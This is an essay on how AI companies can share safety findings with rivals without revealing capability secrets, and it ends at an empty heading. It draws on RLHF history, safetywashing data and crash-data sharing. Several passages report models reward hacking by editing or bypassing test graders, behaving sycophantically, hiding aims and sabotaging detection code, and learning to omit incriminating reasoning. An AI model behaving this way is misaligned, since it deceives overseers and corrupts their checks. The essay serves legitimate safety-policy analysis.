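# Sharing AI safety findings with rivals without revealing capability secrets

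## What a safety finding can reveal to a competitor

A *safety finding* here means anything a developer learns about how an AI model can fail or cause harm, how people can misuse it, or how to prevent these things. For example, a developer may discover that its model deceives testers or cheats on the tasks used to train it. Outsiders cannot easily see such problems, and other developers could often use the knowledge. But a finding can also reveal *capability secrets*, meaning non-public knowledge about training methods, data, scale, architecture or unreleased abilities that would help a competitor build a stronger model. Companies therefore have to decide how much of a finding they can share without revealing these secrets.

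Only a few companies are involved. *AI Integrity* (2026), a report on hidden backdoors in AI models, proposes that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI join a body for sharing threat information. Xiaomi and other Chinese firms train competing models. These companies sell similar products and make them in broadly similar ways. They first train a model on very large amounts of text, then use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task many times, a program or another model scores the attempts, and training makes high-scoring behavior more likely.

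Developers that use similar methods make similar mistakes. OpenAI discovered that, in part of the reinforcement learning for several recent models, the scoring models could read the *reasoning trace*, the text a model writes before its answer. This is unsafe because a model scored on its reasoning may learn to leave incriminating thoughts out of it. According to Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, Anthropic had made the same error in 8% of the training episodes for three of its models. OpenAI found its cases by building a system that scans past training runs for the fault, and any developer that hears of the problem could build something similar.

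Coding offers a second example. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), Xiaomi's technical report on a family of models, describes agents that were supposed to fix software but instead downloaded fixes that human programmers had already published. *Maco-RL* (2026) describes a model that read the answer from the project's version history. Both teams then had to find where their training environments exposed answers. One team could have saved the other this work by sharing what it found.

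### The layers of a finding

A safety finding usually consists of several pieces of knowledge, which differ in what they reveal. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) contains most of them. It discloses that an April 2025 update to GPT-4o made the model sycophantic, and it describes the symptoms, which included flattery and encouragement of anger and impulsive acts. OpenAI traced the cause to several changes that seemed harmless individually but together weakened the main reward that had kept sycophancy in check. One of these changes was a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. Standard evaluations looked good and a few expert testers felt that something was off, but no evaluation required for launch measured sycophancy. To fix the problem, OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions, then returned to the earlier version. The post does not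 include raw material such as prompts, transcripts and code.

| Layer | What a safety team can do with it | What a competitor can learn from it |
|---|---|---|
| That the failure exists | Start looking for it | That the developer has a model able to fail this way |
| Symptoms | Search its own logs, set alarms | How the model behaves, and when in training the behavior appeared |
| Cause in training | Check whether its own training has the same cause | Reward signals, data sources, order of training stages |
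| Test that exposed it | Measure its own models | Ways to draw out a model's best performance; a score to aim for |
| Fix | Apply it | A better training method |
| Raw material | Reproduce the failure, build and check a detector | Samples of the model's work to imitate; internal tools |

The test is often the most valuable part of a finding for safety, because other developers can run it on their own models. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (2026) provides a test for coding tasks that looks for patches that pass a task's tests but behave differently from the correct repair. Of 873 recorded attempts from the data behind one coding model, 19.4% passed with a patch that failed on a case the task described. A developer with this method can measure what share of its own training data rewards wrong answers.

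However, safety tests can also give a competitor useful information. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, point out that evaluators looking for dangerous abilities use techniques that bring out the most a model can do, and a rival can use those techniques in its own product. Their example is the instruction to "think step by step", which is useful in evaluations and is now in the system prompts of some reasoning models. A precise measure of a dangerous ability also lets anyone who wants that ability track their progress towards it.

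Sharing a fix without the method for checking it can harm the recipient. In the same audit of coding environments, language models wrote additional tests to close the loopholes, and 61.9% of those tests rejected the correct solution. A recipient that copied the fix without checking the new tests would have made its training data worse.

Raw material, such as model transcripts, is the most useful to a rival for both improving safety and copying a model's abilities. Xiaomi took transcripts of its model cheating, had the model identify and correct the faulty reasoning, and trained it on the corrected versions. Xiaomi reports that this improved the model's alignment. A rival that obtained another company's transcripts could do the same, or use them for *distillation*, which means training one model on another's outputs to copy its abilities.

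### Three ways a secret gets out

The most obvious way a safety finding can reveal a secret is by stating it directly. When OpenAI explained the sycophancy failure, it said that after the first stage of training, ChatGPT's models learn from example answers written by people or by existing models, then go through reinforcement learning on several weighted reward signals. It named one new signal but gave no weights. Xiaomi disclosed much more. Along with its account of cheating, *MiMo-V2.6* gives the mix of tasks (68% coding) and the size of each training step (1,568 tasks with 16 attempts at each). Xiaomi evidently did not think these figures were worth hiding, so what counts as a capability secret depends partly on the company. An editor who knows the company's list of secrets can catch most direct statements by reading the draft.

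*Inference leaks* are harder to catch. These are secrets that a reader can work out from what a report states, alone or together with other sources. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) concerned faults in service quality, not safety, but it shows how such leaks happen. To explain why a sorting step had gone wrong, Anthropic mentioned in a footnote that its models are too large for one chip and run across "tens of chips or more". The memory capacity of such chips is public, so the remark is a clue to the models' size, though a loose one, since a running model also needs memory for other things. Training dates can leak in the same way. In *Where the goblins came from*, OpenAI traced its models' frequent mentions of goblins to a reward signal and added that GPT-5.5 had begun training before the company found the cause. Anyone who can date the discovery then knows the latest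 that training could have started.

A safety finding can itself reveal a capability secret. Bostrom's *Information hazards* (2011) observes that a general idea, or proof that something is possible, may be all the guidance a well-prepared developer needs. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reported new kinds of failure in a model trained for long-running tasks, after the company had paused access to the model. OpenAI could hardly describe those failures without revealing to rivals that it had such a model in limited internal use.

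The third way a safety finding can reveal a capability secret is by describing a safety fix that also improves the product, a side effect researchers call a *capability externality*. Xiaomi's scoring system gives no reward to attempts it confirms as cheating, and it also ranks honest solutions by quality. When Xiaomi trained its smaller model on code with and without this system, the version without it produced longer and longer attempts, ran into the length limit and struggled to keep improving. The version with it was still improving at step 52. The comparison did not test the penalty for cheating separately from the ranking, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from the safety part. A competitor given the whole system could benefit without knowing this. Editing the finding before sharing it helps little, because removing the secret would also remove the useful content.

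### What to remove, and for whom

Intelligence services have long had to solve a version of this problem. Under *ICD 209 Tearline Production and Dissemination* (2012), a directive from ODNI, the office that oversees US intelligence agencies, analysts write "tearlines", portions of a secret report that more people may read. A tearline keeps the report's substance but leaves out sources, methods and operational detail, and its facts and judgments must stay consistent with the original.

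A tearline combines *sanitization*, which removes or masks particular details such as a number or a name, with *abstraction*, which restates the finding more generally so that the lesson remains without the particulars. *Redaction* is sanitization that leaves a visible gap. Readers can see that something is missing and discount the conclusions accordingly, but a rival can also learn from the gap. An earlier version of *Information hazards* warns that an adversary who notices an attempt at concealment may infer that the hidden idea is valuable. Removing details silently avoids that signal, but a safety team may then rely on a report without knowing how much is missing. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, calls for methods of sanitizing, aggregating or tiering the details of AI incidents so that companies can share them with trusted peers without exposing proprietary information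 about their models.

Who should receive a sensitive detail depends on why it is sensitive. Some details are commercial secrets, and others would help an attacker. *Types of information hazards*, a summary of Bostrom's scheme, classes the second kind as data hazards, which are specific data that create risk once they spread, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen. Publishing a prompt that reliably gets a model to explain how to make a weapon would be reckless, but a rival's safety team has a good use for it and gains little commercially. The amount of computing used in a training run, by contrast, is useless to a criminal but of interest to a competitor. An outside auditor under a duty of confidence might need that figure to judge a risk.

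Companies often cite safety and commercial secrecy together when they withhold information. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes xAI's policy of redacting publications "to protect public safety, national security, and our intellectual property", with unredacted versions available at its discretion to vetted testers and government agencies. Readers cannot tell which reason explains a given redaction, so they cannot tell whether a rival's safety team should also have received the full version. The law can also leave the distinction between safety information and commercial secrets unclear. *AI Integrity* warns that existing antitrust protections may not cover sharing information about attacks on AI training, and urges the US government to rule out treating such information as competitively sensitive.

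In *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share with an International Network of AISIs?*, Thurnherr (2025) proposes a scheme for government AI safety institutes with two separate checks: whether information is proprietary, and whether a leak would advance capabilities or add to security risks. Definitions of an incident pass both checks, so she would share them by default. Algorithmic secrets fail, as do the results of pre-release tests while the model is unreleased, and she would share these with trusted allies at most. Once the model is released, she would have institutes decide case by case whether to share the test results, as they would with detailed evaluation methods. She concedes that the second check has no clear boundary, because research that makes a system safer also tends to make it more reliable.

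### One finding at four levels of detail

The example below shows what a safety report loses when it is made more abstract. The company, the figures and the four reports are invented, but the background is real. *Coding or Cheating?* (2026) explains that developers build coding tasks from public software projects. They take a known fault and its repair, reset the project to the time before the repair, and reward the model if its own version passes the project's tests. One known way to cheat is to alter or delete those tests. Suppose a developer catches its model doing this.

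**Level 1, full training details.**

> We trained the model by reinforcement learning on coding tasks for 900 steps, with 512 tasks per step, 16 attempts at each task and about 30,000 tokens per attempt. From step 310 the model began to edit the test files used to grade it, and by step 500 it did so in 7% of attempts. The files were in a folder that the model could write to, and the grader ran whatever was there. We now restore the tests from a protected copy before grading and give no reward to attempts that touched the test files. The rate fell to 0.2%, and the model's score on our internal engineering benchmark rose by four points. We attach 200 transcripts and our detector.

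These details are ideal for a safety team, which can run the detector, check it against the transcripts, and compare its own model's rate of cheating with the 7%. A competitor can multiply 512 × 16 × 900 to get about 7.4 million attempts, which at 30,000 tokens (word fragments) each comes to some 221 billion tokens. With a guess at the model's size, it can then make a fair estimate of the cost of the run. The competitor also learns that the fix is worth four benchmark points, and gets 200 samples of the model's work.

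**Level 2, the mechanism without the numbers.**

> During reinforcement learning on coding tasks, our model learned to edit the test files used to grade it, which were in a folder it could write to. We noticed when we compared the files before and after each attempt. The behavior nearly stopped once we restored the files from a protected copy before grading and gave no reward to attempts that changed them.

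Most of the leakage is gone, and the rest is close to common knowledge. *Maco-RL* already describes isolating and restoring protected test files. An engineer could still make the comparison and apply the fix the same day, but would no longer know that the cheating began at step 310. A team that trains for 200 steps, compares its files and finds nothing may conclude that its model is honest, when the team only stopped training too early to see the cheating. The third route also remains, since the fix may improve a rival's model whether or not anyone mentions the four points.

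**Level 3, the general pattern.**

> A model in training learned to alter the program that scored it instead of doing the task. Developers should make sure a model cannot write to anything that determines its reward.

A competitor learns almost nothing from the third report, not even that the tasks involved code. A safety team doesn't get the specific check and has to design its own. But the third report is better for some readers. A developer training a model on spreadsheets might think the second report is irrelevant to its work, while the third clearly applies.

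**Level 4, one general sentence.**

> Models sometimes earn high scores in ways their developers did not intend.

This leaks nothing and helps nobody, because every developer in the field knows it already.

In this example the second level is a good tradeoff because the fault lay in who could write to a folder, and folder permissions don't affect how capable a model is. The sycophancy case was harder because the cause was the balance of reward signals, and explaining that cause means disclosing part of how the model was trained. How far a developer can abstract a finding before it stops being useful therefore depends heavily on where the cause lies.

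### Four questions for any disclosure

Four questions make it possible to compare real disclosures with one another.

1. **What did the developer share?** The answer should go layer by layer, since a company can be generous with symptoms and silent about causes.
2. **What did it withhold?** The stated reason matters here too, because a commercial secret and an attacker's tool call for different readers.
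3. **Did the withheld part stay secret?** This is the hardest to establish. A competitor that works out a hidden number has no reason to announce it, so the absence of a known leak is weak evidence that none occurred.
4. **Could recipients act on the rest?** The best evidence is a recipient that ran a check or changed its training as a result. Praise for a company's openness does not answer the question.

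## Safety methods that also make models more capable

Safety findings that also make models more capable are the hardest to share without helping a competitor. The best-known example is *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), in which people compare a model's outputs and the model is trained to produce the kind they prefer. Much of the early work on RLHF was done by alignment researchers, who try to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. It later became a standard part of training commercial chatbots.

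### How RLHF works

For many tasks nobody can write down a formula for the reward, and a system that trains on a crude formula may score well without doing what its designers wanted. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, proposed learning the reward from people instead. They showed a person two clips of a simulated robot or a game-playing program, each one or two seconds long, and asked which was better. A second neural network, the reward model, learned to predict the answers. It gave each clip a score *r* and estimated the chance that a person would prefer clip A to clip B as

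$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r(A)}}{e^{r(A)} + e^{r(B)}}$$

If two clips have equal scores, the predicted chance that a person prefers either one is 50%, and a one-point lead raises a clip's chance to about 73%. Meanwhile, a simulated robot trained by ordinary reinforcement learning to raise its predicted score, and its new attempts supplied more clips to compare. People gave feedback on less than 1% of the system's interactions, and about an hour of their time was enough to teach the robot to do a backflip.

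OpenAI's alignment team later applied the method to GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, describe three steps:

1. Contractors wrote examples of good answers, and the team trained GPT-3 to imitate them. This step used about 13,000 prompts.
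2. The model produced several answers to each of about 33,000 prompts. Contractors ranked the answers, and a reward model learned to predict the rankings.
3. The model answered about 31,000 further prompts, the reward model scored the answers, and reinforcement learning made high-scoring answers more likely.

The team called the result InstructGPT. Contractors preferred the 175-billion-parameter version to the original GPT-3 about 85% of the time. They also preferred a version with 1.3 billion parameters to the full-sized GPT-3, which was more than 100 times larger. On tasks such as summarizing a text, InstructGPT made up information in 21% of cases, compared with 41% for GPT-3. When the prompt asked for respectful language, InstructGPT produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3, though it was no less biased on two standard tests.

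It is hard to say which of these results belong to safety. A summary with fewer made-up facts is safer and also more useful to a customer. A blog post from the time, *InstructGPT, and the arrival of RLHF*, said that even people who cared only about capabilities should take an interest, given what the small model had achieved. But people's preferences don't measure everything a model can do. RLHF lowered InstructGPT's scores on several public tests of reading and translation, a loss that Ouyang and colleagues call an "alignment tax". They recovered most of it by mixing some of the original text-prediction training into the third step. This fix doesn't improve safety by itself, but developers need it to use RLHF without damaging their products.

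OpenAI's InstructGPT paper included the training steps, the dataset sizes and a remedy for the "alignment tax", the loss of performance on some tasks caused by the training. Competitors still had to hire contractors and find realistic prompts, and OpenAI had taken most of its prompts from its own customers. OpenAI therefore withheld something valuable, but it disclosed the method. Describing the method only in general terms would not have protected it much, because a well-equipped laboratory could work out what to try from just the idea of training a language model on human rankings.

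### The dispute over what RLHF research did

OpenAI released ChatGPT, which it had trained with RLHF, in November 2022. A critic commenting on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* cites a UBS estimate that the chatbot had reached 100 million monthly users by January. Because ChatGPT was built partly on alignment research, its popularity raised the question of whether that research had done more to speed up the AI race than to improve safety.

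Christiano (2023), in *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research*, defended his work on RLHF from 2017 to 2020. He argued that researchers can't make much progress on harder alignment problems until someone has put the basic solution into practice and seen where it fails. More ambitious proposals, such as having AI systems debate each other in front of a human judge, also need a model that learns from expensive human judgments. He thought other developers would have adopted RLHF anyway once it mattered to their products, and that safety researchers were too few to account for much of the field's progress. He guessed that his work on RLHF and early language models had sped up AI progress by a few tenths of a percent over those years, bringing powerful AI perhaps a few days closer.

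The critic disagreed and thought RLHF was the only substantial difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3. The critic added that no other laboratory focused on capabilities had built its own RLHF system between the two releases. (Anthropic had, but many of its staff came from OpenAI.) In the critic's view, ChatGPT had advanced AI capabilities as much as $10 billion of investment would have, and at least half of that advance was due to RLHF.

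Christiano answered that the underlying model had also improved a lot since GPT-3. He gave more weight to ChatGPT's training as a conversational assistant and its ease of use, and expected that training the model to imitate good dialogues would have had nearly the same effect.

Two comparisons bear on the question, but neither isolates the effect of RLHF. OpenAI released two models a few months apart: text-davinci-002, trained on the outputs that human reviewers rated highest, and text-davinci-003, trained with a reward model and reinforcement learning. Christiano saw only a modest difference between them. Commenters pointed out that the newer model may also have had different training data, so the difference could overstate or understate the method's effect. The critic cited Microsoft's Bing chatbot, Sydney, which apparently was not trained with RLHF and behaved so badly that he considered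 it commercially unviable. Another commenter thought Microsoft had trained it poorly, since it repeated itself in ways that other models without RLHF did not.

The two sides came closer to agreement once they quantified the claim. The critic estimated total AI investment at $200 billion to $500 billion a year, which made $10 billion an increase of 2% to 5%, and Christiano said he could probably accept that. Christiano estimated that holding back ChatGPT would have delayed powerful AI by one to four weeks, while the critic estimated eight to sixteen. Both figures are guesses about the effect of releasing ChatGPT, of which RLHF was only a part.

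Another commenter argued that the research could not have helped in either case. If others would have developed RLHF anyway, the safety work on it made no difference, and if they would not have, it did harm by advancing capabilities. Christiano replied that doing something earlier and in a different way matters even if someone else would eventually have done it, and that harm has to be weighed against the benefits. The same reasoning applies to a company deciding whether to share a method. If its rivals are three months from finding the method themselves, the company loses at most three months of advantage by publishing, while every model trained in those months could be safer. However, the company rarely knows how close its rivals are.

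### Measuring the side effect

In *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022) argue that researchers should measure how safety methods affect general capabilities instead of debating it. They call these side effects capability externalities and identify them by comparing models. If a method improves a model's score on a safety test and its general abilities stay the same, the gain is clearly one of safety. If its general abilities rise too, the effect on total risk is uncertain, because a more capable model avoids some accidents but can do more damage. One of their examples is training on human preferences, which can raise general abilities because users prefer smarter models.

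They therefore propose that anyone who claims a safety improvement should report how much the method raises both the safety score and a standard measure of general ability, such as accuracy at recognizing images. They prefer that safety researchers avoid methods that raise both. They answer the objection that some safety problems can only be studied in more capable models by saying that plenty of other people are already building those models. Christiano's case for RLHF conflicts with this, because he thinks safety researchers had to build the basic method themselves to learn from it.

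The second measurement would be very useful to a company with a finding to share, since it is the nearest thing to an estimate of the advantage the company would give up by sharing. It could also be a capability secret. In the previous section's hypothetical example, a developer's fix for cheating raised its model's benchmark score by four points. If the developer published that gain, it would be following Hendrycks and Mazeika's advice, but it would also be telling its rivals that the fix was worth copying.

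Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, applied a related idea to the tests themselves. They asked whether popular safety benchmarks measure anything that general ability does not, and worked as follows:

1. They collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 benchmarks of general ability, covering subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense, and put each benchmark on the same scale.
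2. They used principal component analysis, a statistical method that finds the weighted combination of benchmarks along which the models differ most. A model's score on this combination became its capability score. The combination accounted for 70.8% of the variation among the chat models.
3. They ran the models on safety benchmarks, scored so that a higher number always meant a safer model.
4. For each safety benchmark they computed the Spearman correlation, which compares the order of the models on two lists. At 100% the most capable model is also the safest, and so on down the list. At −100% the order is reversed.

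| Safety benchmark | What a high score means | Correlation with capability score |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Answers questions about long texts (used in research on supervising very capable models) | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Recognizes everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
| ANLI | Handles sentences chosen to fool earlier models | 81.5% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Gives answers that people would prefer | 78.7% |
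| Discrim-Eval | Treats demographic groups alike in decisions | 33.2% |
| CrowS-Pairs | Avoids stereotypes | 28.5% |
| Human-written jailbreaks | Resists prompts meant to defeat its safeguards | −31.4% |
| Sycophancy | Does not just repeat the user's opinion | −66.8% |
| WMDP, biology | Lacks knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

For comparison, two benchmarks of general ability had an average correlation of 67.5% with each other. By that standard, the tests in the top five rows are ordinary capability tests. Ren and colleagues found that around half the safety benchmarks they examined were closely tied to general ability or to the amount of computing used in training. They call it "safetywashing" when a developer presents a capability gain as safety progress.

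The choice of measure can matter as much as the topic. Calibration means that a model's confidence matches how often it is right. Across chat models, one common calibration measure, the Brier score, had a 95.5% correlation with plain accuracy, while another, the root mean square calibration error, had only a 20.1% correlation. A developer that reported a better Brier score for a new model might only be showing that the model knew more.

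These figures show that more capable models tend to score higher on TruthfulQA, but not whether a particular method for raising the score would make a model more capable, so they do not measure capability externalities in Hendrycks and Mazeika's sense. They can still indicate where sharing would be most useful. A lagging rival's score on ETHICS will probably rise as its models improve, even without help. Resistance to jailbreaks and sycophancy showed no such tendency in 2024, so a rival is less likely to fix those problems just by making its models more capable.

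The models in the study are now old, and the closest thing to a later replication found a weaker pattern. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026) examined safety tests for agents, which are models that carry out tasks with software tools. Among 21 models, the correlation between capability and the study's misalignment measure was −0.45. Adding 19 newer models shrank the correlation to −0.16, and among the new models alone it was about zero. Correlations also averaged near zero among models from the same organization, while models from different organizations with similar general knowledge scores differed in safety. This suggests something besides capability, perhaps a company's methods or priorities, accounts for much of the difference. If it is the methods, companies know things about safety that their rivals will not learn just by building stronger models, which is a reason to share them.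 This is tentative, though, because the comparisons within organizations rest on only six companies.

Other recent work gives reasons to expect capability and safety to diverge. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) notes preliminary evidence from several benchmarks that more capable models are easier to attack or misbehave more often when they act on their own. Safety scores also depend on how a test defines safety. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) observes that a test may rate GPT-5 as less safe than GPT-2 because GPT-5 can help design a weapon and GPT-2 cannot. This also explains the −87.5% for biological weapons in the table, since that benchmark counts dangerous knowledge itself as the failure.

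### Anthropic's study of reward hacking

Researchers call the kind of cheating described in the previous section *reward hacking*, because the model exploits the grader instead of doing the task. In November 2025, Anthropic's *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* showed that this can lead to much worse behavior than cheating. MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues started with a model that had not yet had any safety training and taught it ways to cheat, either by training it on invented documents that described them or by explaining them in a prompt. They then trained it by reinforcement learning on real coding tasks from Anthropic's production training, choosing tasks they knew a model could cheat on. One trick was to make the program exit early with the code that signals success, so the grader recorded a pass although no test had run.

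The model learned to cheat, as the researchers expected. At about the same point in training, it also began to misbehave in ways that nobody had rewarded. When they asked about its goals, it reasoned about hiding its real aims in half of its responses. When they asked it to write code to help detect reward hacking, a task from their own research, it tried to sabotage the work in 12% of attempts. Ordinary RLHF made the model behave well in conversations similar to the RLHF training, but it still misbehaved when working as an agent. A developer that tested only the chatbot could have concluded that the problem was gone.

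The study probably overstates how often this happens in practice, because the researchers gave the model knowledge about cheating and chose vulnerable tasks. But it shows that this can happen in training tasks that a leading company uses, which is what another developer most needs to know.

Three remedies worked, and a rival would gain something different from each:

- **Preventing the cheating.** Closing the loopholes removes the cause. It also means that the model earns reward only for solving the task, which should make it a better programmer. Xiaomi's experience with its scoring system, though it combined several changes, points the same way. A rival would probably gain in both safety and capability.
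- **More varied safety training.** Adding situations in which the model acts as an agent to the RLHF stage extended its good behavior beyond conversation. The gain here is mostly in safety, and a rival would have to pay for it by building the extra training material.
- **Inoculation prompting.** The researchers added a line to the training prompt telling the model that cheating was acceptable in this setting. The model went on cheating in more than 99% of attempts, but its misalignment fell by 75% to 90%. The likely explanation is that a model which cheats with permission does not learn to think of itself as one that breaks rules.

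Unlike RLHF, inoculation prompting can be disclosed with little risk of giving away capability secrets. The method can be described in one sentence, any developer that uses reinforcement learning can try it, and it does not make a model better at coding. It may still have some commercial value, because a company that can tolerate a few loopholes spends less on finding them all. That saving is small compared with the gain from a stronger model, and Anthropic evidently did not think it worth protecting, since it published the wording of its prompts and said it had begun using the technique to train Claude.

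The paper similarly described the tricks the model used, the tests that revealed its misalignment and the order of the training stages. Anthropic did not release the production coding tasks or disclose the size of the model. This matters little to a rival, which can use its own coding tasks to check whether cheating has the same effect. It matters more to an outside auditor, who would need to know how many of the real tasks had loopholes and how often models exploited them during training to judge whether Claude itself had been exposed to the problem. *Open problems and fundamental limitations of RLHF*, a post about a 2023 paper on the method's weaknesses, argues that developers should disclose details of their RLHF training because some of those details could indicate risks.

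### Research areas that rivals could share

The examples so far suggest that the capability externality depends on the particular method. Bucknall and colleagues tried to judge it for whole areas of research. They list four risks of cooperation on AI safety between rival states, mainly the United States and China. The work could advance AI capabilities everywhere, and they give RLHF as an example of safety research that does this. It could help the rival more than the state that shares. It could expose sensitive information about other strategic technology, such as weaknesses in a country's digital infrastructure. It could also let the rival do harm, for instance by hiding a backdoor in software that both sides use.

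They applied these risks to four areas and judged two of them less challenging for rivals than the others:

| Area | Main reason for the judgment | Remaining danger |
|---|---|---|
| Verification (ways to check claims, such as how much computing a training run used) | Confirms what a party has already claimed, so it need not improve any model | Inspectors may see other things in a data center |
| Shared protocols (safety frameworks, definitions of an incident) | Write down what all parties already know | A state may bend the standards to suit its own industry |
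| Infrastructure (shared computers and research software) | Has many uses, including building stronger models | Misuse of the computers, or tampering |
| Evaluations (tests of what models can do) | Can reveal how to get the best performance out of a model | Joint tests may require access to each other's models |

The researchers ranked the areas by reasoning about each one and did not measure any of the risks. They say that rivals should not avoid infrastructure and evaluations altogether, and they find exceptions within the areas. For example, testing the systems that monitor and control a model seems less risky to them than testing the model itself.

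Companies would have to adjust the ranking because a state worries about exposing its infrastructure, while a company worries about its training methods and customers, and may keep safety knowledge to itself for commercial gain. Verification could be harder between companies than between states if the claim to be checked is itself a secret, as the computing budget of a training run often is. The case for shared protocols applies better to companies, but these protocols are low-risk because they contain only what everyone already knows. Another developer would therefore not have learned from them that a model that cheats on its coding tests may go on to sabotage safety research. Companies can still use protocols to agree in advance on what counts as an incident and who should hear about it, so that they don't have to negotiate this during one.

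## Companies that treat safety knowledge as a competitive asset

Sanitizing a safety finding to remove capability secrets only helps if the company is willing to share what remains. Some companies may not be, because knowing how to prevent failures can itself win customers. The best evidence comes from the self-driving car industry, where researchers asked people who work with crash data why companies don't share it.

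### Interviews with self-driving developers

In *My Precious Crash Data*, Sandhaus, Hwang and colleagues (2025) studied why companies rarely share records of crashes and near-crashes. In 2023 they interviewed twelve people from twelve organizations by video for 50 to 90 minutes each, then sorted the responses into themes. Half of the participants worked in the traditional car industry and half in specialized self-driving technology.

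All the participants saw benefits in sharing. One complained that self-driving cars in the San Francisco Bay Area collect the same data over and over. Earlier research had attributed the lack of sharing to privacy concerns and the volume of data, but the participants thought companies could solve both problems. Most already blurred the faces of people on the road. Sandhaus and colleagues suspect that privacy is sometimes an excuse for not sharing.

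They found two deeper reasons. The first is that a crash dataset contains knowledge that cost a lot to produce. A car's sensors record continuously without marking the dangerous moments, so a company has to decide what counts as dangerous and then find it. One participant's team searched for people lying on the ground, where cyclists and motorcyclists often end up after a serious collision. Another participant's company had 600 to 700 people in the United States labeling data. Many participants said that identifying a safety problem could take more time and money than solving it.

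The second reason is that participants saw safety knowledge as a private advantage, even though they agreed that safe roads are a public good. One called data "the new gold", because the first company to find a solution is the first to reach the market. Many believed their own company was ahead in something, such as labeling or filtering data. Most also held on to data in case it proved valuable later.

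The participants were also worried about inference leaks, since the way a company collects and labels data reveals how its system works:

- The times and places a company records show which situations it considers hazardous.
- The structure and labels of the data show how the company will use them to train its models. One participant said a reader could work out how the sensors are designed.
- Some recordings come from prototypes and features that the company has not released.
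- The choice of incidents shows where the cars fail, and therefore what the company is trying to fix.

Blurring faces does not stop these leaks. Removing the labels would stop some of them, but the labels also make the data useful to another safety team.

The study may understate how secretive the industry is, because people who agree to be interviewed are probably more open than their colleagues. Sandhaus and colleagues recruited through personal contacts, since companies' concern for their intellectual property made open recruitment difficult. They heard only Western views, and they relied on interviews without observing the work.

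### Sorting public from private safety knowledge

Sandhaus and colleagues propose dividing safety knowledge into two tiers. Companies would share what is essential for safety and could keep the design insights that give them an edge. For example, they could build a shared simulator of crash-prone road situations. One company might contribute a scene in which a cyclist appears from behind a parked truck, without sharing the original recording or the model that handles it. This abstraction would keep most details of sensors and models private.

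It would not remove the second reason for secrecy, however. The participants thought that knowing which situations are dangerous was itself an advantage, so a company that contributed to a library of them would still be giving up something it values. Sandhaus and colleagues therefore also suggest incentive programs to offset the cost of preparing data, better-designed reporting rules, and universities as intermediaries. Several participants said they would be more open to sharing with academics, which brings a company some prestige and exposes less to competitors. Current reporting rules in Europe and the United States often require only general facts, such as the month of a crash, the manufacturer and whether anyone was hurt.

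AI developers may behave differently from self-driving car companies. *On closed-door AI safety research* (2025), a post based partly on conversations with laboratory staff, points out that a self-driving company cannot deploy its cars until it shows they are safe, while a developer of language models faces no such barrier. Avoiding crashes is also a large part of what buyers of self-driving cars pay for, whereas people pay for chatbots mainly for other reasons. If the comparison holds, AI developers would be most protective of safety knowledge that improves the product, such as a reliable way to stop reward hacking, and would have less commercial reason to guard research on remote catastrophes.

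### Google DeepMind's publication rules

In 2023, before the current rules, Google decided that its researchers could publish AI papers only after the company had a chance to use their findings in its products, according to Fox Business' *Google, OpenAI to restrict public AI research releases as competition heats up*, which cites the Washington Post. One reason was concern that Google's papers had helped OpenAI build ChatGPT.

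In April 2025 the Financial Times reported, based on interviews with seven current and former scientists, that Google DeepMind had tightened its publication rules. *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) recounts that the laboratory had introduced a tougher internal review and a six-month embargo on some strategically sensitive papers about generative AI. This made it harder to publish work that revealed valuable techniques or exposed weaknesses in products. Sherwood News' *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* adds that, according to researchers, DeepMind had held back work in which Google's models performed worse and work on weaknesses in OpenAI's models. DeepMind replied that it remained committed to publishing and was updating its policies so that its teams could continue to contribute to the wider research community.

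The rules were not aimed at safety research in particular, and *On closed-door AI safety research* credits DeepMind with publishing a long paper on its approach to the safety of artificial general intelligence. But a rule against exposing weaknesses affects safety findings directly, since most of them describe a weakness. Sanitization can't solve this, because removing the weakness would remove the finding. An embargo also creates a particular risk for safety, because other developers may train and release models with the same flaw before the embargo ends. If the flaw is in a rival's model, DeepMind could avoid most of that risk by telling the rival privately.

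DeepMind's co-founder Demis Hassabis confirmed the general trend in January 2026, when he told Albergotti (2026, *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis and the paradox of AI progress*) that commercial pressure prevented companies from sharing some research as openly as before. He was speaking about AI research in general, and called the change a shame but understandable. Nolan, writing in August 2026, mentions no relaxation of DeepMind's rules.

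People at leading laboratories often told Albergotti that secrecy makes little difference, because researchers change jobs so quickly that their employers might as well publish. Nolan cites Zeki Data, a firm that tracks technical staff, which found that 25% of the researchers and advanced engineers who left DeepMind in the previous 12 months went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI. These people can take safety knowledge with them, but also capability secrets, and nobody separates the two. Developers that hire none of them learn nothing this way. *On closed-door AI safety research* quotes a former OpenAI employee who also said that breakthroughs spread informally, but the post says they are unlikely to reach laboratories in China that way.

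Secrecy may have encouraged some of these moves. Zeki's researchers think the stricter rules may have made DeepMind less attractive to people who want to publish. The current and former staff who spoke to Nolan gave other reasons for the departures, including pay, low morale and the chance to own stock in a competitor before it goes public.

### What staff at OpenAI and Anthropic say

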